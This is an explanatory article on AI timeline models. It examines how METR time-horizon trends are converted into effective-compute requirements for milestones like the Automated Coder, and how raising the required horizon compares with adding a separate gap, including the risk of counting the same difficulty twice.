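# Effective-compute gaps beyond task time horizons in AI timeline models

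## Time horizons, effective compute and the requirement that remains

An AI timeline model gives a quantitative forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Several of these models forecast when AI will do all the programming at a company that builds AI, because progress might speed up a great deal after that. They extrapolate the length of task that AI systems can complete, and many then add an allowance, usually called the gap, for whatever those tasks leave out.

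*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the source of the dates in the AI 2027 scenario, lists seven hurdles for an AI system to clear. The first is completing software projects that would take a skilled person a month, with an 80% success rate and at a human's cost and speed. These projects come with clear instructions and automatic tests, and require changing at most 10,000 lines of code. The system would then have to handle codebases of up to 500,000 lines, work from vague descriptions without tests, and manage several interlocking projects at once. Finally, it would have to learn a company's own specialised projects and become far cheaper and faster.

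Today's best models show the same gap between benchmark scores and job performance. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on real work tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

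METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker that METR updates as it tests new models, sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length. (Where it has no reliable timings it falls back on estimates.) An AI agent then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in simplified form is

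p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds, and METR fits a and b to each agent's record. The 50% horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half, so ln t = a/b. At the 80% horizon, ln t = (a − ln 4)/b. The 80% horizon is therefore always shorter, and how much shorter depends on b, which determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

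Time horizons are measured in hours of human labour, not calendar time or the agent's running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right. Lifland and Jurkovic equate two work-years with 4,000 hours, which makes a one-month task about 167 hours of work. A 16-hour horizon is two working days.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would not help an employer with the tasks it always fails. The task must also be a single, connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems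 as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR's human testers start each task without prior context, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. It thinks its timings probably overstate how long an expert who does such work every day would need. So a task listed at eight hours may take well under eight for the engineer whose job is in question.

The curve relies on the assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption and recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, the difficulty for AI hardly rises. Elsewhere the assumption holds fairly well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Frontier models passed the 30-minute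 mark some time ago, so this affects how to read the historical trend more than it affects estimates of their current horizons.

### Where the measurements stand

The 2025 paper estimated a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Models have since become too capable for the tasks to measure well. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" in a February progress report, and in March METR (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

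On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder, a news site, reported that month that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, which is only a lower bound. The 80% horizon is shorter, in a range where the suite still has plenty of tasks. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours, though other reports put it closer to 3. By mid-August the tracker had no newer entry.

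METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but judgment lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The updated suite can measure longer time horizons, but with less certainty at the top of its range, because the human times for the longest new tasks are estimates.

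Because METR doesn't trust the Time Horizon 1.1 suite above 16 hours, people have also begun to infer horizons from other scores. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of that index to estimate that the most powerful models available can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He may be right, but the suite can't be used to confirm his estimate.

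The level of the horizon is less certain than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty about human completion times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, or roughly five months of progress if horizons double every four months. This error is small compared with the disagreement over how long a horizon is long enough, for which Lifland's 80% interval runs from one month to 1,200 years.

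### Effective compute

The time horizon trend might bend, because growth in computing power may slow as chips or money run short, and AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 to replace the AI 2027 forecast, therefore tracks progress in effective compute rather than calendar time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and software efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each unit of it.

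Suppose a developer uses 10 times as much compute as before, and its algorithms become 10 times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown by a factor of 10 × 10 = 100, or two orders of magnitude (OOMs), with one OOM (a factor of ten) from each source. In the model, the developer could have got the same result by using 100 times the compute with its old algorithms. Physical compute can be counted directly, but algorithmic efficiency has to be estimated by comparison, such as by measuring how much less compute a new method needs to match an older model.

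### The superhuman coder and the Automated Coder

The AI 2027 forecast predicts when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. A company has an SC when it could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 agents for every human research engineer it has, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers could run 3,000 agents, and each would do in an hour what takes the best engineer nearly four working days. The agents must be able to code in any researcher's area of expertise and implement experiments, but they don't need to come up with ideas or decide which experiments are worth running.

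The AI Futures Model uses a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), which is AI that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. The project may use 5% of its compute to run the AC, the same share as for the SC, but the AC doesn't have to provide the SC's thirtyfold multiplication of headcount and speed. The compute limit still matters because a project gains little from an AI that replaces its engineers but uses up the compute they needed for experiments. A gap estimate for one milestone can't be applied unchanged to the other, because part of the SC's gap accounts for agents becoming much cheaper and faster than people, and an AC needs less of that improvement.

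Both milestones matter to forecasters largely because of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding or AI research. An uplift figure means little without a specified task and baseline. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using an AI model that METR assigned at random. Participants with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, an uplift of 1.8 over Opus 4.6 on this one task. The uplift over working without AI could be much larger.

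The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both figures can be true, because employees' output can rise much faster than the company's progress if something other than their labour limits that progress. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

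### The equation

With these terms in hand, the whole question fits on one line:

log₁₀ E(milestone) = log₁₀ E(required horizon) + gap

E is effective compute. The left side is the amount a developer needs to reach the milestone (SC or AC). The first term on the right is the amount at which AI reaches the required horizon, which is the time horizon a forecaster thinks an AI must show on benchmark tasks before the gap starts. Calculating this term requires a formula for how the horizon grows. The gap is the further progress, in OOMs, required to reach the milestone after that.

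Because these are logarithms, adding a gap means multiplying effective compute. Say that the required horizon needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, or 3 OOMs, and that the gap is 1.5 OOMs. The milestone then needs 4.5 OOMs, about 32,000 times today's level. A forecaster who forgot the gap would announce the milestone when developers still had a factor of 32 to go. Lifland and Jurkovic count their gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate, which comes to the same thing so long as a month at that rate stands for a fixed number of OOMs. (The "effective FLOP gap" in Tom Davidson's earlier takeoff model is a different quantity, running from AI that can automate 20% of tasks to AI that can automate all of them.)

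A forecaster can set the gap to zero and put all the difficulty into the required horizon. Lifland thinks a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about six months on the real distribution of work tasks, measured by how long the best humans take. On an extrapolation of METR's tasks, with METR's way of timing people, his figure becomes 10 years. A forecast with a 10-year horizon and no gap can be as cautious as one with a one-month horizon and a large gap.

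The gap can also be negative, meaning that AI would take over the coding before it reaches the required horizon on benchmarks. This happens if benchmark tasks are harder than real tasks of the same nominal length. For instance, human testers fail some of METR's tasks, so the times of those who succeed understate the tasks' difficulty. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%. A company might also manage to split its month-long projects into week-long pieces, in which case a forecaster's requirement of a one-month horizon would be too high.

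Most of the available evidence suggests a positive gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by algorithm. According to OpenAI's own count, reported in Russian in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's suite, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a 50% success rate on tasks of 16 hours or more. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may change the mix as models improve, but it would have to be far off for the gap to be negative.

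## Turning a time-horizon trend into an effective-compute requirement

The AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Its developers chose this method because they consider METR's suite the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. They could instead have used, for example, the compute needed to train something like a human brain, as some older forecasts did. METR plots horizons against model release dates, so the developers first have to replace the dates with effective compute.

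### From release dates to effective compute

The model's developers first simulate AI progress as if only humans did the research. Researchers and their experiment compute produce research effort, which accumulates and makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns. Lifland explains in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that a tenfold gain in software efficiency takes β orders of magnitude of accumulated research effort. The developers set β by fitting the simulation to the past. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives the leading AI company's effective compute on any date.

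The simulation gives the effective compute for every date, and METR's trend gives the horizon for the same date. Pairing these values produces a curve of the horizon against the logarithm of effective compute.

Lifland has said that the timeline model puts GPT-5 four OOMs of effective compute above GPT-4. The two GPT models came out 29 months apart, in March 2023 and August 2025, so effective compute grew by about 0.14 OOMs a month. When the timeline model came out, his median estimate of the horizon's current doubling time was 5.5 months. One doubling therefore requires roughly 0.75 OOMs, or between five and six times as much effective compute.

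The developers then extend the curve to the required horizon and read off the effective compute at that point. If they use the optional gap, they add it to this figure. The result is the model's effective-compute requirement for an Automated Coder. Nobody has built tasks that take years, so beyond METR's longest tasks the curve describes a hypothetical extension of the suite.

The first simulation leaves out AI's own contribution to research because the model can't calculate how much AI speeds up research until it has a level of effective compute for the Automated Coder, which the conversion is meant to supply. The omission mattered little when the model came out, since Lifland's median parameters implied that AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1. It may matter more now. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, effective compute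 has been rising faster than a humans-only simulation would show. The model would then underestimate how much effective compute each recent doubling of the time horizon took, and would set the Automated Coder's requirement too low unless the developers corrected for it.

One reader of the model's announcement doubted that replacing dates with effective compute improves the forecast. Progress in computer chips followed the calendar closely for decades and followed the industry's revenue and investment less well, so a forecaster who had made the same kind of substitution in 1990 would probably have done worse. Cumulative investment fitted much better, though still slightly worse than calendar years. But the reader accepted that the horizon trend would break if people stopped investing in AI altogether, and it's hard to see why a partial slowdown in investment wouldn't then slow the trend. The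 two approaches give similar forecasts while investment grows exponentially, but they diverge when growth in compute slows. The developers expect that to happen within a few years if AI hasn't automated a good deal of work by then.

### What each doubling costs

Let c be the number of OOMs of effective compute needed for the next doubling of the time horizon, and let each later doubling need f times as many OOMs as the one before. The developers call f the doubling difficulty growth factor. When f is below 1, each doubling needs fewer OOMs than the last, and the horizon grows superexponentially. When f is 1, every doubling needs the same number of OOMs, and when f is above 1, each needs more than the last.

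Going from today's horizon H₀ to the required horizon H* takes n doublings, where

n = log₂(H*/H₀)

and their total cost is

c + cf + cf² + … + cfⁿ⁻¹ = c(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f)

or simply cn when f = 1. The whole requirement is then

log₁₀ E(AC) = log₁₀ E(today) + c(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) + gap

Suppose c is 0.75, as in the rough calculation above, and today's 80% horizon is four hours, Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Nine doublings would bring the horizon to about one work-year, and sixteen to about 130 work-years, close to what Lifland required when the model came out. The table gives the effective compute required, in OOMs, before adding any gap.

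| f | One work-year (9 doublings) | 130 work-years (16 doublings) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.75 | 12 | Never reached |
| 0.99 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.75 |

The last column follows from the formula. For any f below 1, fⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total requirement approaches c/(1 − f) but never exceeds it. At f = 0.9, this limit equals ten times today's requirement per doubling. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute.

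The same formula shows how abruptly this happens. Write L for the limit c/(1 − f), and x for the OOMs of effective compute gained since today. Allowing for fractions of a doubling, the horizon is

H(x) = H₀(1 − x/L)⁻ᵏ, where k = ln 2 / ln(1/f)

At f = 0.9, k is about 6.6 and L is 7.5 OOMs. The horizon is still under three work-years after 5 of those OOMs, but more than 100,000 work-years after 7.

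A value of f just below 1 makes little difference, as Lifland pointed out on AXRP. At 0.99 the growth is technically superexponential, but there are too few doublings before the milestone for the reductions in required effective compute to compound. A forecaster therefore needs to know the value of f, not just that it is below 1. Changing f alone could move the Automated Coder's arrival by two decades, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives this sensitivity as one reason for building an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33.

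### Why the developers expect doublings to get cheaper

Lifland puts 90% of his weight on f below 1. In the AI 2027 forecast, he had put 45% on superexponential growth, 45% on exponential growth and 10% on something slower. He told AXRP that he already thought superexponential growth was more plausible then, but he wasn't sure how much empirical support it had, and other people seemed to disagree.

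Lifland's main argument is that AI should eventually beat the best humans at practically every task, however long. Its success rate would then never drop below 80% at any task length, so its 80% horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity. On METR's logistic curve, the 80% horizon grows without limit if b, the steepness, falls towards zero while a stays above ln 4, which means that success would have to stop falling as tasks get longer. Lifland expects the curve to flatten like this, though he acknowledges that it may not have started to. He also thinks the horizon trend is more likely to bend upwards gradually than to stay exponential and then suddenly jump to infinity.

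Lifland measures a task by how long a suitable person would take, assuming they would eventually finish, and he counts the AI as successful only if it is at least as efficient as that person. An infinite horizon means that an employer would never do better to hire the human, however long the task. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that anyone who insists on an exponential trend has to give up this natural reading of a horizon, because under an exponential there is always some task length beyond which the human does better.

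One of the model's authors offered a toy version of the argument in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. Suppose that a person's performance on a task rises in a straight line with the time they spend, from a starting level h₀ at a rate h. An AI starts from a higher level a₀ but improves at a lower rate r. The person catches up at

t = (a₀ − h₀)/(h − r)

which is the AI's time horizon. As r approaches h, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon shoots up, even if r itself improves at a steady pace. The commenter who worked through this model, a physicist, objected that performance doesn't rise in a straight line. Results tend to improve with the logarithm of the compute an AI spends on a problem, and then hit a ceiling. He expected much the same of people, who also can't work on one problem for much more than 40 years. The toy model shows how an infinite horizon could come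 about through ordinary improvement, but the particular curve it produces depends on the straight lines.

Lifland's other reason is that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, while going from 100-year to 500-year tasks seems to require few. An AI that can plan, notice its mistakes and change course over a century already has most of the skills it needs for five centuries. Improving these skills also helps at many points within a long task and across many different tasks. Lifland admits that he has had trouble making the argument formally sound.

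He used this intuition to choose f. He wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in horizon would be, without looking at what his answers implied for f, and then picked the value that best matched them. He also gave some weight to how well the curve fitted past data. His method for the AI 2027 forecast had been cruder: he set each doubling to take 0.9 times as long as the last because that seemed roughly reasonable.

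Past data can do little to test Lifland's view. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Hilton says it is unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. He is talking about the fit to recent measurements, and Lifland says his own belief in an eventual bend hardly depends on them, so the two views don't directly conflict. But nearly all of Lifland's 90% must then come from theory. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, similarly accepts that there is a good argument for an infinite horizon eventually, but adds that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be.

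Horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, but Kokotajlo leans against reading this as the beginning of the bend. Scores on other benchmarks also sped up, and the argument for superexponential growth doesn't apply to those. Companies also began to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) very quickly in 2024, and they can't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning accounts for most of their training compute. Fithian's result is another reason for caution, because horizons would have risen quickly between 2 and 30 minutes whatever f is beyond that range.

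The physicist on the AI Futures Project's blog raised the more basic objection that replacing human coders doesn't require an infinite horizon. Someone who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time writing software does 10 years of it. An AI that reliably completes 10-year tasks is already superhuman by that standard, and an exponential trend reaches 10 years without any bend. Chess engines passed the best humans long ago without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. His other argument, that a finite machine can't have an infinite horizon, is less convincing because Lifland's definition only compares the AI with a person who has as long as they need.

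But the first part of the objection seems right. If AI will one day beat humans on tasks of every length, the time-horizon curve has to go to infinity at some point. But it might not start bending until after it reaches the required horizon, and then the bend wouldn't affect the forecast. Lifland needs the argument about skills, or his expectation of a gradual bend, to get from an eventual infinity to a value of f that applies to the next ten or fifteen doublings.

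### Whether a steeper curve brings the milestone closer

Another reader of the announcement argued that even if the developers are right about f, the Automated Coder might not arrive any sooner. More effective compute makes AI more capable, which raises its horizon on METR's tasks and, separately, makes it more useful for research. Lifland's arguments for a low f are about how capability translates into METR's horizon. They don't show that capability will grow faster or that AI will become useful sooner.

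The reader illustrated this with four levels of effective compute, X1 to X4, where AI is now at X1. A forecaster assumes an exponential trend, on which AI reaches some long horizon at X4, and expects the Automated Coder at that level too. The forecaster then learns that the trend is superexponential and that AI will reach the same horizon at X2. The forecaster should now expect the Automated Coder at X2 if usefulness for research rises in lockstep with the horizon, but still at X4 if the two are unrelated. The reader thought the right estimate was probably in between, perhaps X3, and that the model's forecasts should therefore be slightly later.

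Lifland replied that a very high time horizon is direct evidence that an AI is an Automated Coder, which is why the developers use horizons to set the requirement. He added that the model has an optional effective-compute gap. He saw no reason to expect that a trend in uplift, if a good one existed, would give a higher requirement. His quick guess was that it would give a lower one, since people had reported much more uplift from Claude Opus 4.5 than from Sonnet 4.5.

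The reader wasn't satisfied, because a high horizon is evidence that AI can do the research company's coding only insofar as it is evidence of high capability. They allowed that the argument about skills might also apply to usefulness, if the last few skills an AI picks up make an unusually large difference to research. They still thought that METR's graph was the best tool available and that its trend was superexponential, so they were unsure how to include the objection in the model.

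Whether the objection works depends on how a forecaster chose the required horizon. Suppose they chose one work-year because they think an AI that can do year-long projects could replace a coding team. With the numbers in the table, lowering f from 1 to 0.9 cuts the requirement from 6.75 OOMs to 4.6, and it should, because the ability that matters to them arrives with less effective compute. Lifland's reply is good in this case.

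Now suppose that the forecaster started with the intuition that the Automated Coder was 6.75 OOMs away, and picked one work-year because an exponential trend would reach that horizon by then. Lowering f changes their reading of METR's graph without giving them evidence about the Automated Coder, so the requirement should stay at 6.75 OOMs. To keep it there at f = 0.9, they could either raise the required horizon from one work-year to about 7,600 work-years or keep the horizon at one work-year and add a gap of 2.2 OOMs. At f = 0.8 only the gap would work, because the curve reaches infinity after 3.75 OOMs and no required horizon can correspond to more than that.

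Forecasters' choices are probably a mixture of the two. Kokotajlo nearly concedes this when he considers switching his own settings to an exponential trend. He isn't sure whether to keep the same required horizon, because changing the trend's shape changes what he takes a horizon to mean. If so, f and the required horizon aren't independent, and a forecaster who lowers one while holding the other fixed will sometimes get a date that is too early.

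The meaning of a horizon is also least clear where f has the most influence. METR asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could take over a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job on its own. METR says there is no right answer, because its suite has no tasks that involve interacting with a person. If Lifland defines a horizon as the ability to do real projects of that length, a high horizon is direct evidence, but he can't be sure that extrapolating from METR's self-contained tasks measures it.

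So part of the objection still holds, and a gap is a sensible way to make the correction, but its size has to depend on f. In the example above, the forecaster needs no correction at f = 1 and a correction of 2.2 OOMs at f = 0.9. The model runs many simulations with different values of f, so the gap would have to be larger in the simulations where f is lower. If the model draws the gap and f independently, the simulations where doublings require the least effective compute will still put the Automated Coder too close.

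In his reply, Lifland doesn't give a default size for the gap or say whether the standard settings include one, or why. When another developer outlined the calculation, he went straight from the required horizon to the effective compute of an Automated Coder. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the gap is normally off. If so, the required horizon has to account for everything METR's tasks leave out, which would help explain why Lifland once set it at more than a century of work.

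## Raising the required horizon or adding a separate gap

A forecaster who thinks METR's tasks are easier than real work can either require a longer horizon on those tasks or require a shorter one and add a gap to account for the difference. The AI 2027 forecast contains a model of each kind, and Lifland supplied numbers for both. The time-horizon-extension model extrapolates METR's trend to a single distant target. The benchmarks-and-gaps model stops at a much shorter horizon, then adds months of progress for what benchmark tasks leave out.

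### Ten years of METR's tasks for six months of real work

Lifland estimates that the required horizon on real coding work is six months, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. In the appendix to his forecast with Jurkovic, he reasons that an AI that can fairly consistently do six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a horizon under a week is very unlikely to be enough. He wanted to put more weight on very long horizons than his lognormal distribution allowed, but he expected horizons to be growing so fast by that point that the difference wouldn't matter much.

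The equivalent requirement on METR's tasks was 20 times this figure, or 10 work-years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

He raises it partly because even much longer versions of METR's tasks would lack difficulties that come up in real jobs. He guesses that poor feedback is the most important of these. An engineer often has to work out whether a change was an improvement, whereas an agent on a METR task has a goal that a computer can score.

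Lifland's other reason is that METR's testers, whose times set the task lengths, are fairly competent but not the best in the world. They also aren't always experts in the task, and they start without prior context. When METR had testers fix issues in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the code. If an AI has a one-month horizon based on the testers' times, the company's best engineer might need only a few days for the same work.

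A factor of 5 to 18 would account for most of Lifland's factor of 20 and leave little for poor feedback or other reasons. But he expects familiarity to matter less on long tasks, because someone who spends a year on a project has time to learn the codebase. So 5 to 18 is probably too high for the task lengths he has in mind. He doesn't say how much of the factor of 20 comes from each reason.

However, Lifland thinks METR's tasks might be harder than real work in some ways. For instance, some of the scoring is unrealistically strict. A manager might accept nearly finished software and ask for a fix, where an automatic scorer would record a failure. Lifland gives this less weight than the reasons for raising the requirement. He admits that 1,200 years sounds high but finds it plausible that the tasks or the human timings are very far from what a superhuman coder has to match.

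The factor of 20 isn't unusually large for this measure, since METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work. METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels. If real AI research engineering follows the same pattern, its horizon will stay a roughly constant factor below the horizon on METR's tasks, and multiplying the required horizon by a constant is the right correction.

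Lifland set the required success rate at 80% for both figures. An AI whose skills were as evenly spread as a person's would need a rate somewhat below 50%, because Lifland requires the AI to match METR's times. Those times come only from people who finish the task, so a typical human would often fail to match them. Current AIs have much less even skills. He guesses that one that succeeds on 40% of tasks at human cost and speed would reach only 45–50% with ten times as long, because it lacks some skills altogether. He might require 90% or more for such an AI. He expects a superhuman coder to be better at planning and correcting mistakes, and settled on 80%, partly because METR reports that figure. He ignored uncertainty about the rate because any change in it could also be expressed as a change in the horizon.

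In addition to a required horizon, the time-horizon-extension model includes a separate allowance, with a median of four months, for making the agents 30 times faster and cheaper. Raising the horizon couldn't replace this allowance, because agents don't become cheaper by learning to do longer tasks.

### Jurkovic's month and a half

Nikola Jurkovic, Lifland's co-author, required a time horizon of only 1.5 months on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two work-years. His main argument is that METR's human testers have a horizon of only about 90 minutes. People with 90-minute horizons regularly build large software projects, so an AI might beat humans at many coding tasks as soon as it reaches 90 minutes. He considers 10 years, which is Lifland's median, a sensible upper bound on the required horizon.

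Jurkovic also thinks that an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues. That may well be right, but it is less demanding than the forecast's milestone, a superhuman coder, which has to do all of the coding. The part that still needs a colleague's input may be most of the remaining difficulty.

The argument from the testers' 90-minute horizon is better. It shows that a horizon on METR's scale isn't the length of the longest job a person or AI can do, but it doesn't show which horizon to require instead. METR's testers work alone and lack context that a company's engineers have, so we can't tell from their failures how well the engineers would score. Lifland could accept the 90-minute figure and still believe that an AI needs a far longer horizon than a person does, because the AI's skills are more uneven.

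### A lower starting point when the gaps are separate

The benchmarks-and-gaps model begins with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering tasks on which human experts had up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when AI will match the best humans on it, then how long the time horizon will take to reach about one month. They add the other gaps, such as larger codebases and vaguer instructions, only after these steps. They thought one month was about right for the low end of difficult coding projects. However, their simulation uses an interval of 8 to 1,000 hours, and a lognormal distribution with those bounds has a median of about 89 hours, a little over two working weeks.

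Lifland and Jurkovic start the required horizon at one month and let it rise as an AI crosses the gaps. The other requirements stay fixed once they are added, so after an AI can handle large codebases, every later milestone also includes codebases of the same size. They let the horizon rise because it is a general measure of difficulty, which can't stay fixed while a task gets harder in some other respect. For example, a project takes people longer if a manager takes away the tests and gives only a vague description. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the horizon will reach about six months by the time an AI has crossed all the gaps, which they consider reasonable for very difficult coding projects.

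Lifland's requirements in the two models are therefore nearly the same. Six months is also the horizon he thought a superhuman coder needs on real work. A later correction to the forecast makes clear that the benchmarks-and-gaps model measures horizons in top experts' time, so its one month and six months should be compared with that figure, not with the 10 years, which are on a different scale. Directly comparing the models' headline requirements of one month and 10 years would wrongly suggest that his views differ by a factor of 120.

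The starting horizon has to be lower than the final one because AI keeps improving while it crosses the gaps. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps, excluding cost and speed, add up to about 18 months of progress at the 2024 rate. An AI that could do six-month projects at the start of those 18 months would be able to do considerably longer ones by the end.

### Counting a difficulty twice

A forecaster who uses the 10-year horizon requirement and also adds the 18 months of gaps would count the same improvement twice. Lifland raised the requirement to 10 years partly because METR's tasks give better feedback than real work does, and one of the gaps is for working without that feedback.

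It would be wrong to conclude that anyone who adds a gap must go all the way down to one month on METR's tasks, however. The 10-year figure is 120 times the one-month figure, and different parts of that factor have different causes. Lifland gives no breakdown, but say for illustration that his factor of 20 consists of a factor of 5 for METR's slower human timings and a factor of 4 for missing difficulty. The remaining factor of 6 is the growth from one month to six while AI crosses the gaps:

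120 = 5 × 4 × 6

A forecaster who adds a separate gap still needs the factor of 5, because a month of a top expert's work would take METR's testers five months. The factors of 4 and 6 should be dropped, because the gap now represents the difficulty behind the first and the growth behind the second takes place during the gap. The right starting horizon on METR's tasks is therefore five months, rather than one month or 10 years.

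With a doubling time of 4.5 months, a factor of 120 takes about 31 months. The conversion accounts for about 10 of them. A forecaster who kept the 10-year horizon and also added the gaps would count the other 21 twice. A different breakdown would change the numbers, but some double counting would remain unless METR's human timings explained the whole factor of 20 and the horizon did not grow during the gaps.

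If a user switches on the optional gap in the AI Futures Model but keeps a required horizon chosen to cover everything METR's tasks omit, the model's date will be too late.

### What a longer requirement is worth

If time horizons grow exponentially, a forecaster can convert a gap into an equivalent increase in the required horizon. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, an 18-month gap spans four doublings, so it has the same effect as requiring a horizon 16 times as long. This equivalence no longer holds if doublings get faster.

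The figures below are simple arithmetic, not outputs of the AI 2027 simulation. They start from the forecast's initial 80% horizon of 15 minutes and use its median first doubling time of 4.5 months. They leave out AI's effect on research speed, the cost and speed allowance, and all uncertainty in the inputs. The last column uses the forecast's superexponential setting.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, exponential | Months, each doubling 10% faster |
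|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 6 months | 12.0 | 54 | 32 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never reached | 45 |

For example, going from a 15-minute horizon to one of 10 working years (20,000 hours) is an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 45 × (1 − 0.9^16.3), or 37 months.

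Raising the required horizon from 10 years to 1,200 years adds 6.9 doublings. These take about 31 months under exponential growth, but only about 4 months in the last column, because by then each doubling takes less than a month. In that column, even an infinite requirement adds only about 8 months to the 10-year one.

So a forecaster who starts from 10 years and believes that AI will need another 18 months of progress cannot represent that belief by lengthening the horizon, even to a million years. Starting lower helps only a little, since even from a one-month requirement, the horizon becomes infinite within 17 months. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, the time needed to go from 10 years to infinity would shrink to under three weeks.

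In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, host Daniel Filan suggested to Lifland that the exact requirement hardly matters once the curve is heading to infinity, because making it 1,000 times longer would add only a few seconds. Lifland answered that this depends on how strong the superexponential is. With the numbers in the table, Filan's claim holds only for requirements very close to the asymptote. A thousandfold increase adds about 5 months if the requirement starts at 10 years and about 11 months if it starts at one month.

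The same effect distorts Lifland's own correction. He multiplied his requirement by 20 for reasons unrelated to the shape of the trend. That factor adds 19 months under exponential growth and about 5 in the last column. The April 2025 simulation used one kind of growth in some runs and the other kind in the rest, so the same missing difficulty added very different amounts of time.

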